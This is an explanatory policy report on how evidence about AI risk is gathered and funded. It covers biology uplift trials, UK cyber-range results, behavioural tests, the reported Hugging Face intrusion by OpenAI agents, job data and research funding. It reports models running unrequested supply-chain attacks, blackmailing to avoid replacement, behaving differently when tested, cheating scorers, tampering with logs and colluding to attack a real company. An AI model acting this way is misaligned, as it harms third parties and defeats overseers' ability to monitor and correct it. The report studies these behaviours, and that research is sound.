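### What a repeat would need

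Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. The co-author writing for METR suggests repeating such trials every six months. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its own trial, but no trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026.

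A repeat of the same size would again be too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting one, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025. If the forecasters are right that 11% will succeed with language models in 2030, and the internet-only rate stays the same, a trial with 153 people would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. The forecasters could then lower their estimates of the risk after another result of "no significant effect", even though AI had helped.

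One solution is to recruit more people. Another is to rely less on whether someone finishes everything and make progress through the intermediate steps the main measure. Active Site got much more information from those steps because more people reached them. If it used this measure next time, it would have to establish how closely progress through the early steps is related to making a virus from start to finish, which is what the forecasts of an epidemic depend on.

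## What have studies settled about cyberattacks, loss of control and jobs?

In Active Site's biology trial, researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Researchers have rarely run such trials on cyberattacks, loss of control or job losses. They rely mostly on simulations, employment records, tests of how models behave and investigations of real incidents. Each of these has settled narrower questions than the ones people argue about.

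### Attacks on a simulated network

Security specialists used to disagree about whether an AI model could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself or only speed up parts of one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, studies this with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

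AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete.

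Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but too few to measure its success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between three and six successes about 37% of the time. The second range is a further reason to think the later version had improved.

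The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route through it. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had solved it. The numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

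| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Chance can't explain the difference between the old and new models on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 of computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

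However, a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones, so the result shows what they can do once inside. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since better tools or a larger budget might have improved their performance. But the mistake made the attack easier, so the results may overstate how often the models would succeed from outside.

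### Why a success rate in a range is not a rate of harm

AISI instructed the models to attack, switched off their safeguards and gave them a way into the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to respond.

Even slightly alert defenders could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching, and defenders have a fixed chance of stopping it at each step (the chances are invented).

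| Chance of stopping the attack at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

Real defenders wouldn't have an equal and independent chance of detecting an attack at each step. Those who missed the first ten steps might well miss the rest, and a model might learn to avoid detection. A low success rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because attacks are easy to repeat. Someone with a 2% chance against each of 50 networks has nearly a two-in-three chance of breaking into at least one.

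The probability that an attack succeeds is only one of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' formula for expected damage. A cyber range measures only part of that probability, because the AI model starts with access to the network.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides some evidence on how well models hide from defenders. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored 52% and 51% on tasks that required evading detection. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" can mean different things and no one was monitoring AISI's network.

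AISI tested models with their safeguards switched off, which is relevant to public models because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In AISI's cyber tests, one open-weight model trailed the leading models by only four to seven months. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach the level of GPT-6 Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

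Records of real attacks provide a partial check. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain some of the increase. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* adds that the NCSC found the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and cheaper. If so, most of AI's added risk so far comes from the number of attacks, which a cyber range doesn't measure.

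Studies have therefore settled that a model can carry out a complete attack on an undefended network. How often models would succeed against a competent security team remains unknown. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

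### Behavioural tests

Researchers who study loss of control want to know whether a model would act against people's intentions if given the opportunity. In a behavioural test, they put the model in a situation where misbehaving would help it reach a goal, then count how often it misbehaves.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests of this kind. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to compromise software that other people rely on and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without getting it. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models faced the same test, this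 is good evidence that the newer one was more prone to the behaviour in that setting, but the 29.2% rate can't be assumed to hold in ordinary work.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes these figures harder to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email and a reason to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 7% of the runs where it stated that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs could explain part of the difference. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

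An invented example shows how recognition could hide a danger. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 2% of the time when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 20% = 5.6%

If the next version behaves in exactly the same way but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

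The developer would see misbehaviour fall by half, although the model's behaviour in real use had not changed. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may misbehave because the story seems to call for a villain.

Some researchers object to how people design and report these tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compares research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers are reading too much into striking anecdotes, as the ape researchers did. The paper criticises studies that lack control conditions, lack a clear theory of what they are testing, or describe a model's output in words that assume an intention. A control condition for the blackmail test would be the same emails without the threat of replacement. If the model still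 resorted to blackmail, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

Later evidence answers some of this criticism, because it comes from tests designed to measure hacking skill rather than misbehaviour. Every leading model that AISI examined tried to use forbidden shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One model, working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. These findings make it hard to argue that models break rules only in stories written to tempt them, but they don't show whether a model has any lasting aim beyond completing the task.

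### The Hugging Face incident as evidence

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 11 to 13, 2026, gave researchers evidence that they could not have ethically produced on purpose. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's technical report, released on August 26, established whose agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers that report and an independent one released the same day.

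Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

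The investigators also looked into why the agents did it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in their hacking test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. At least one agent refused to take part after judging the activity malicious, according to an extract on the forum page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

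The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can coordinate an attack without being told to. It is also some evidence that misbehaviour isn't confined to artificial scenarios, since the victim was a real company. But the agents were taking a test at the time, so the incident is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it, which is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring in July was inadequate. Some sceptics had expected monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Better monitoring might still have done so, and people did eventually stop the agents.

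The incident's implications for power-seeking are less clear. The agents were pursuing a high score, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they sought power for its own sake. People who worry about loss of control have long argued that an AI system might seek access and resources simply because they are useful for almost any goal, and the incident fits that argument. But it provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, which was the main dispute in FRI's 2023 collaboration.

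The incident also doesn't show how often agents behave this way. About 58% of the agents joined in, but they were reading one another's messages, so this was closer to one event than to 700 separate decisions. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such behaviour is clearly not a one-off, but nobody can calculate how common it is without knowing how many times agents ran without problems.

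OpenAI controlled the investigators' access. Wijk and colleagues state that they noted every OpenAI redaction that was important to their conclusions, but a commenter on the forum page objected that the terms were far too restrictive. METR wants future investigators to be allowed to run the models involved and examine their training data. Investigators could then repeat the episode in a sealed environment, remove the message board, and see whether the agents still attacked.

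### Young workers in exposed jobs

The main dispute about jobs is whether AI has already reduced hiring of young people. The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, in a series of papers that began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. In August 2025 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Older workers in the same occupations had fared much better.

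A relative fall of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs have disappeared. Suppose an economy starts with 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If the first group shrinks to 89 while the second grows to 110, the ratio between them falls from 1 to 0.81. That is a relative fall of 19%, although only 11% of the exposed jobs have disappeared.

The Stanford team compared workers within the same firm, so a company hiring fewer people of every kind wouldn't produce the gap. But their method can't rule out other changes that affect the same occupations. The most plausible is remote work. Jobs that AI can do are mostly done on a computer, and many people now do them from home. Managers may find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet and so prefer experienced staff, whether or not the firm uses AI.

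To test this, the Stanford researchers removed occupations suited to remote work and still found a gap. This suggests remote work isn't the whole explanation. But most highly exposed jobs can be done from home, so the test leaves out many of the workers the dispute is about. Remote work could still account for part of the 19%.

Other researchers have found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, which is compatible with the Stanford result. Suppose 20% of young workers would normally hold highly exposed jobs, and 11% of those jobs vanish. That affects 2.2% of young workers. If three-quarters of them take other work or go back to study, youth unemployment rises by about half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss among the usual ups and downs. The Stanford team also reported no widespread displacement in 2026.

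So the gap is well documented, but its cause will be hard to establish without data on when each firm adopted AI.

### A trial that contradicted its forecasts

People who expect AI to replace programmers usually assume that it makes programming much faster. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and for each task METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The table shows the change in the time they took when they could use it.

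| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Every group expected AI to save time, but the developers took longer when they used it. Even after finishing the work, they believed that AI had sped them up. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may therefore be badly wrong, at least for this kind of work.

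Because METR assigned AI at random, the trial is good evidence that AI caused the slowdown. But it covered a small group of experts using early-2025 tools, and newer tools soon made the result out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

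METR considered these later figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with. As a result, the trial missed much of the work where AI might save the most time. Randomised trials get harder to run as a tool becomes more useful, because people become less willing to risk being assigned to work without it.

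Neither trial measured employment. A firm whose programmers work faster may need fewer of them, or it may take on projects that used to be too expensive and hire more.

### Comparing the four kinds of evidence

| | Speed | Realism | Ability to show cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Hours or days to run, but months to build | Limited, especially without defenders | Good for comparing models on the same network |
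| Behavioural test | Usually days or weeks | Low if the model recognises the test | Good if researchers change one thing at a time |
| Incident | Unpredictable, then weeks to investigate | High | Weak unless investigators can recreate it |
| Observational data | Months or years | High | Weak when several changes happen together |

The more realistic kinds of evidence are slower or harder to obtain, and they are worse at showing cause. A government that wants to know what a new model can do should start with simulations and behavioural tests, because there won't be any employment records or incident reports yet. To find out how much harm AI is doing, it needs incident reports and observational data, even if they take a long time to collect.

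Simulations are also becoming a slower way to get evidence than they look. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Only six of the tasks in AISI's collection of smaller hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all six every time, so AISI could no longer measure the model's upper limit.

Researchers can use one kind of evidence to improve another. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents may coordinate through a shared message board, and researchers could measure how much the board matters by running a behavioural test in which only half of the groups have one. AISI can use reports of real attacks to choose which weaknesses to include in its ranges. It plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would let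 it measure separately how often a model gets in. AISI would need to add a security team to measure how often the model would then get caught.

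## How can governments pay for faster evidence?

Active Site's trial of whether AI helps novices with virology tasks began on June 26, 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results almost eight months later, on February 18, 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken the ones they tested. Governments can pay for faster evidence, but speeding up the laboratory work would save little time, because it took less than a quarter of those eight months.

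### Where the time goes

Preparations for the trial began long before June. According to a co-author's post for METR, a team of four worked on it for over a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting approvals and recruiting participants.

Researchers need funding before they can gather evidence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, aims to decide on most proposals within six months, but its own budget can be late. The US fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026, and the bill to fund the NSF was still a draft on November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Some studies are never funded. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with AI safety and ethics researchers, describes a fully planned experiment on how people interact with AI. The researcher lost a major grant and could not cover the cost of about $300,000.

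An ethics committee has to approve any experiment on people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that approval, experiments and interpretation together could take weeks to months. Researchers may also need each developer's cooperation. Active Site, for example, could get models without biological safety filters only from their developers.

Recruitment wastes a lot of effort. For Amazon's uplift study, Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and the researchers checked every registration by hand, but they ended up with only 527 usable teams.

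Once Active Site's trial had begun, the longest delay came after the last laboratory session on August 22. Analysis, writing and review took 180 days, about three times as long as the laboratory work, and part of this was a security review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped pay for the trial, explained in *Latest from the FMF* that an advisory board would decide whether and when to release the results.

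Governments can pay researchers to get approval, negotiate access and recruit volunteers before the next model comes out, because most of this work doesn't depend on which model is being tested.

### Why private money falls short

Evidence about AI risk is useful to many people who don't pay for it. Suppose a trial costs $1.9 million and its results are worth $1 million to each of five developers and $5 million to everyone else (the benefits are invented). No single developer would pay for the trial, although its results are worth $10 million in total, more than five times its cost.

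Developers can avoid this problem by pooling their money, as they do through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's AI Safety Fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, on which a leading model outscored most virologists. This shows that industry-funded research can produce results that are awkward for developers.

However, developers who pay for research can choose what to measure. They have good reasons to study whether their own model is safe to release, but less reason to pay for a comparison with a rival's model or for years of data on job losses. Testing can also put a developer at a disadvantage. A company that finds that its model helps attackers may have to delay the release or add filters that also block legitimate scientific questions, while a rival that never ran the test avoids both, at least for a while.

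Universities don't automatically produce the missing evidence. Some researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said their supervisors had discouraged them from working with human participants, or that their institutions saw little value in empirical methods. A new grant programme may therefore attract few good applications at first, unless it also pays for training and experienced staff.

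### Who pays now

Britain has the largest dedicated public programme. In October 2025, the science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. This funding was meant to maintain existing operations, and inflation would have reduced its value each year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced another £120 million for AISI. If the institute spends it evenly over the three years to 2029/30, its annual budget will rise by two-thirds.

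The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the increase came after concern had grown over security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

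AISI has produced a lot for its funding. By March 2026, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, published a report on trends in their capabilities and grown to over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). It also funds outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million from AISI and its partners.

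The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on a much smaller budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 is nearly eight times CAISI's at $1.30 to the pound, even without the extra £120 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six and adds that AISI has more than three times the staff.

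| Funder | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million | Testing models, research and grants |
| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A new laboratory, surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| UK AI Economics Institute | £23 million extra over three years | Effects on jobs, productivity and living standards |
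| US CAISI | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Testing models and developing standards |
| EU AI Office | Up to €9.08 million, tendered in 2025 | Outside technical help with assessing risks |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Research and testing |

The NSF is far larger, but only a small part of its work concerns AI risk. In 2023 it announced $10.9 million in grants for research on safe AI systems, through a programme partly funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by 57% for fiscal 2026. Congressional negotiators instead released a bill that provided $8.8 billion, down from $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that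 total federal science funding is set to fall in 2027.

Philanthropists can spend more on a topic than a government agency does. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million of technical AI safety research, four times CAISI's annual budget. The Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention charity Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded Active Site's $1.9 million trial, which had no government grant.

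### Matching the money to the question

An *in-house testing team* is best for finding out what a new model can do, especially if the work involves classified information or pre-release access. AISI is the clearest precedent. Its staff already have access agreements with the major developers, so they don't have to negotiate access to each new model. But such teams are hard to staff, because the people they need can earn much more at AI companies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI should recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

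*Fast small grants* are useful when a capable team already exists and needs only modest funding. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped set up Fast Grants in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research. Scientists could apply in under half an hour, and the organisers promised initial decisions within 48 hours. They eventually gave out more than $50 million. In a later survey, 64% of the recipients who responded said their work would not have happened without the grant. Recipients have a reason to credit their funder, so the true share may be lower.

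For AI risk, a small grant could pay for a missing control condition in a behavioural test or a new analysis of an existing trial's records, but not for a large laboratory trial. Even the abandoned $300,000 experiment would have been too expensive for a Challenge Fund grant. Governments already have some faster procedures. The NSF's RAPID grants, for example, have offered up to $200,000 for urgent work without the usual outside review.

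A *standing trial* is best for a question researchers need to ask repeatedly. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the protocol. Hospitals randomly assigned patients to one of several treatments or to usual care, and the organisers could drop or add treatments without starting another trial. After about 100 days, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not help.

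*Prizes* suit problems where a solution is easy to recognise but nobody knows who will find it. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. The winning team received $4 million. A similar prize could reward a safety test that models cannot distinguish from ordinary use. But prizes are a poor way to find out whether AI helps novices, because a well-run trial that finds no effect is as valuable as one that finds a large effect. Britain's new £15 million AI Challenge Prize instead rewards useful products, starting with health.

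*Milestone contracts* work well when researchers need someone to build something. The US National Institutes of Health launched its $1.5 billion RADx programme in April 2020 to get more COVID-19 tests made. Experts spent about a week examining each promising proposal, and the companies that passed received money in stages as they met technical targets. Three months after the launch, the programme awarded seven companies a total of $248.7 million to increase production. A government could use the same method to buy a simulated network with active defenders. It could pay first for a design, then a small working version, and then the full network, and drop a weak contractor after the first stage.

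*Funded expert panels* are useful for choosing which studies to run, and for questions that no experiment can answer. The US intelligence community paid for the forecasting tournament that identified the first superforecasters. A government could pay a panel of forecasters to be available at short notice. With such a panel, it could have asked within days of the Hugging Face intrusion how their estimates of loss of control had changed. A panel costs much less than a trial, but asking the same people more often won't produce new facts.

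### A standing uplift trial

A government could combine RECOVERY's structure with Active Site's laboratory tasks. In the METR post, the trial's co-author suggests repeating the trial every six months, or recruiting continuously when governments need constant evidence.

1. An ethics committee approves one protocol for the whole programme and afterwards reviews only the changes. Developers agree in advance to supply new models without biological safety filters, and staff keep a list of volunteers they have already screened.
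2. Before each round, forecasters predict the success rate in each group. They also say how different results would change their estimates of the risk of an epidemic.
3. Staff randomly assign the volunteers to use the newest models and the internet, or the internet alone.
4. Volunteers spend eight weeks on the same harmless tasks as in earlier rounds.
5. Analysts run code that they wrote before the round, and the organisers publish the main results by a fixed date, whatever they show.

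If the analysis took four weeks and the security review two, the results would be ready 14 weeks after the round began, compared with 34 weeks in 2025–26.

Each round would need its own internet-only group. People may get better at finding information online, or online instructions may improve, so comparing new AI users with the 2025 internet-only group could be misleading. The organisers should also keep the set of models fixed within a round. In 2025, participants got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended, so nobody can tell how much either model contributed to the result.

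Collecting forecasts first would help the organisers choose the size of each round. Active Site approached FRI only in August 2025, as Parry and colleagues report, which was too late to change the number of participants. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 8.56 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (r − p)²

where p is the expected success rate with the internet only, r is the expected rate with AI, and 8.56 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference with the trial's one-sided test.

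| Source of the expected success rates | Internet only | With AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | about 75 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | about 115 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | about 280 |

Based on the superforecasters' estimates, the trial would have needed nearly four times as many people as the planners chose. The actual success rate among people using only the internet was close to the superforecasters' forecast. Nobody could have known beforehand that the superforecasters would be closest, but the disagreement would have been a warning that the trial might be too small.

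Suppose each round has 250 people per group, roughly the number needed to detect a doubling of the real rate. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each. If every cost rose in proportion to the number of people, a round of 500 would cost

500 × $12,400 = $6.2 million

This is probably too high, because the co-author says that most of the costs are fixed. If 60% of the original $1.9 million was fixed (an assumed figure), that part would stay at $1.14 million and each participant would add about $5,000. A round would then cost

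$1.14 million + 500 × $5,000 ≈ $3.6 million

Two rounds a year would therefore cost about $7 million to $12 million. That is between a tenth and a sixth of AISI's planned annual budget before the October increase, but it could be more than CAISI's entire budget. The $7 million figure may be too low. Active Site's participants already worked in two shifts a day, so a trial with three times as many people would need more laboratories or longer rounds.

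The co-author also writes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true if everyone in the AI group can choose between several models, as in 2025. But comparing two models would require another group of 250 participants, which would cost at least $1.2 million on the same assumptions.

A cheaper programme could keep rounds at their original size and measure progress through the intermediate steps. Two such rounds would cost at most $3.8 million a year, but the organisers would still need some larger rounds to validate that measure.

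Even a 14-week trial would be too slow to guide the release of every model. Developers would still need quick written tests, and the trial would show how well improvements on those tests predict success in the laboratory. Releasing a model before the trial ends is reasonable only if the developer can tighten the model's safeguards later. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do that, so it would need stronger evidence before release.

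The trial would also leave out trained biologists. A government worried about skilled attackers should pay for a pilot study with trained biologists now instead of waiting until the novice trial is running smoothly.

### The risks of speed

Fast funding can produce many studies that are too weak to be useful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials at the US drug regulator reviewed registered trials of possible treatments and found that only about 5% of the trial arms were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer. Many hospitals ran small trials of the same drugs when they could have joined a large one. Funders of AI research could make the same mistake by giving ten teams enough money for only 15 participants each. A shared protocol would let those teams combine their results.

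Haste can also lead researchers to change a trial's rules after it starts. On the second day of its trial, Active Site relaxed the requirement for moving on from the first task because few people were passing. After the trial, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success by four-fifths, because the small quantities of DNA they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They did this before learning which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour a particular result. A longer pilot might have revealed both problems before the trial began.

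*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks researchers to explain how they chose their tasks, as far as security allows. It also warns that company employees may be more technically skilled than many of the attackers they stand in for. Funders could require this kind of reporting in every grant, since it adds little delay and helps readers judge whether a quick study is good enough for the decision they face.

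Funders may also influence what researchers study or publish. Two of the 2025 trial's funders had seats on the advisory board that authorised publication. There is no sign that they tried to suppress the results, but it would be safer to keep funders off the board. Free access to models can also make researchers dependent on the companies that provide it. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models another part of the same government tests. If the lab ever studied the risks of those models, the companies shouldn't be able to withdraw the credits over an unwelcome finding.

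Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. A government that wants others to trust its evidence could fund an independent body for several years at a time and let that body decide what to publish.

Some findings, such as exactly which AI advice got novices past a difficult step, could help people trying to make a dangerous virus. Large trials also teach laboratory skills. At the 2025 success rates, two rounds a year with 500 people each would give about 150 more people a year experience in producing a harmless virus. The added danger is probably small, since universities teach similar skills to many more students, but the organisers should still screen volunteers.

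A security board could remove dangerous details and still publish the success rates. The rates themselves could be sensitive if they showed that AI had suddenly become very helpful to novices, because attackers would learn that AI was worth trying. In that case, the board could delay publication while developers strengthened their safeguards. The protocol should set a maximum delay, such as 90 days, so that nobody can use the review to suppress an unwelcome result.

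## What can governments require developers to reveal?

Developers already hold some of the evidence missing from disputes about AI risk, whereas repeating the trial with novices would take months and cost millions of dollars. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched records of more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic announced the incidents within days of OpenAI's admission.

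That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs, a rate nobody outside the company could have calculated. But in all three cases, a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. A model in a properly sealed test would have found it much harder to reach anyone. The rate among connected runs may have been far higher, but calculating it would require knowing how many there were.

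### Five ways to get at the evidence

The AI researchers and legal scholars who want policymakers to speed up the production of evidence suggest several ways to do it, five of which are directly relevant to the disputed risks.

Testing before release would help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, because testers can measure a model's marginal risk before attackers have access to it. The scholars want outsiders to take part and to publish the conditions they worked under: who paid them, how much time and access they had, whether they could report bad results, and what the developer did with their findings. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a rushed test.

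Sharing information about safety practices matters most for assessing the risk of loss of control. Some sceptics expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, and developers know how often their own monitoring has done so. The scholars want developers to share this information with the public as well as governments, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice a harm.

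*Monitoring after release* would help measure AI's effects on jobs and cybercrime. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major AI companies, found that they were least open about how people used their models, which is the information labour economists lack.

*Legal protection for outside researchers*, or a safe harbour, would let them test how well safeguards work. This often requires jailbreaking a model, which breaks the developer's terms of service and may lead to a ban or a lawsuit. A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules and report flaws responsibly. FRI's experts expected safeguards to greatly reduce epidemic risk, but that reduction depends on the safeguards being hard to get around.

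*Building consensus among experts* can establish in advance what would count as evidence, although it produces no new data. For example, experts could agree on which trial results would show that a model makes a biological attack more likely. FRI's sceptics and concerned participants disagreed about this kind of question.

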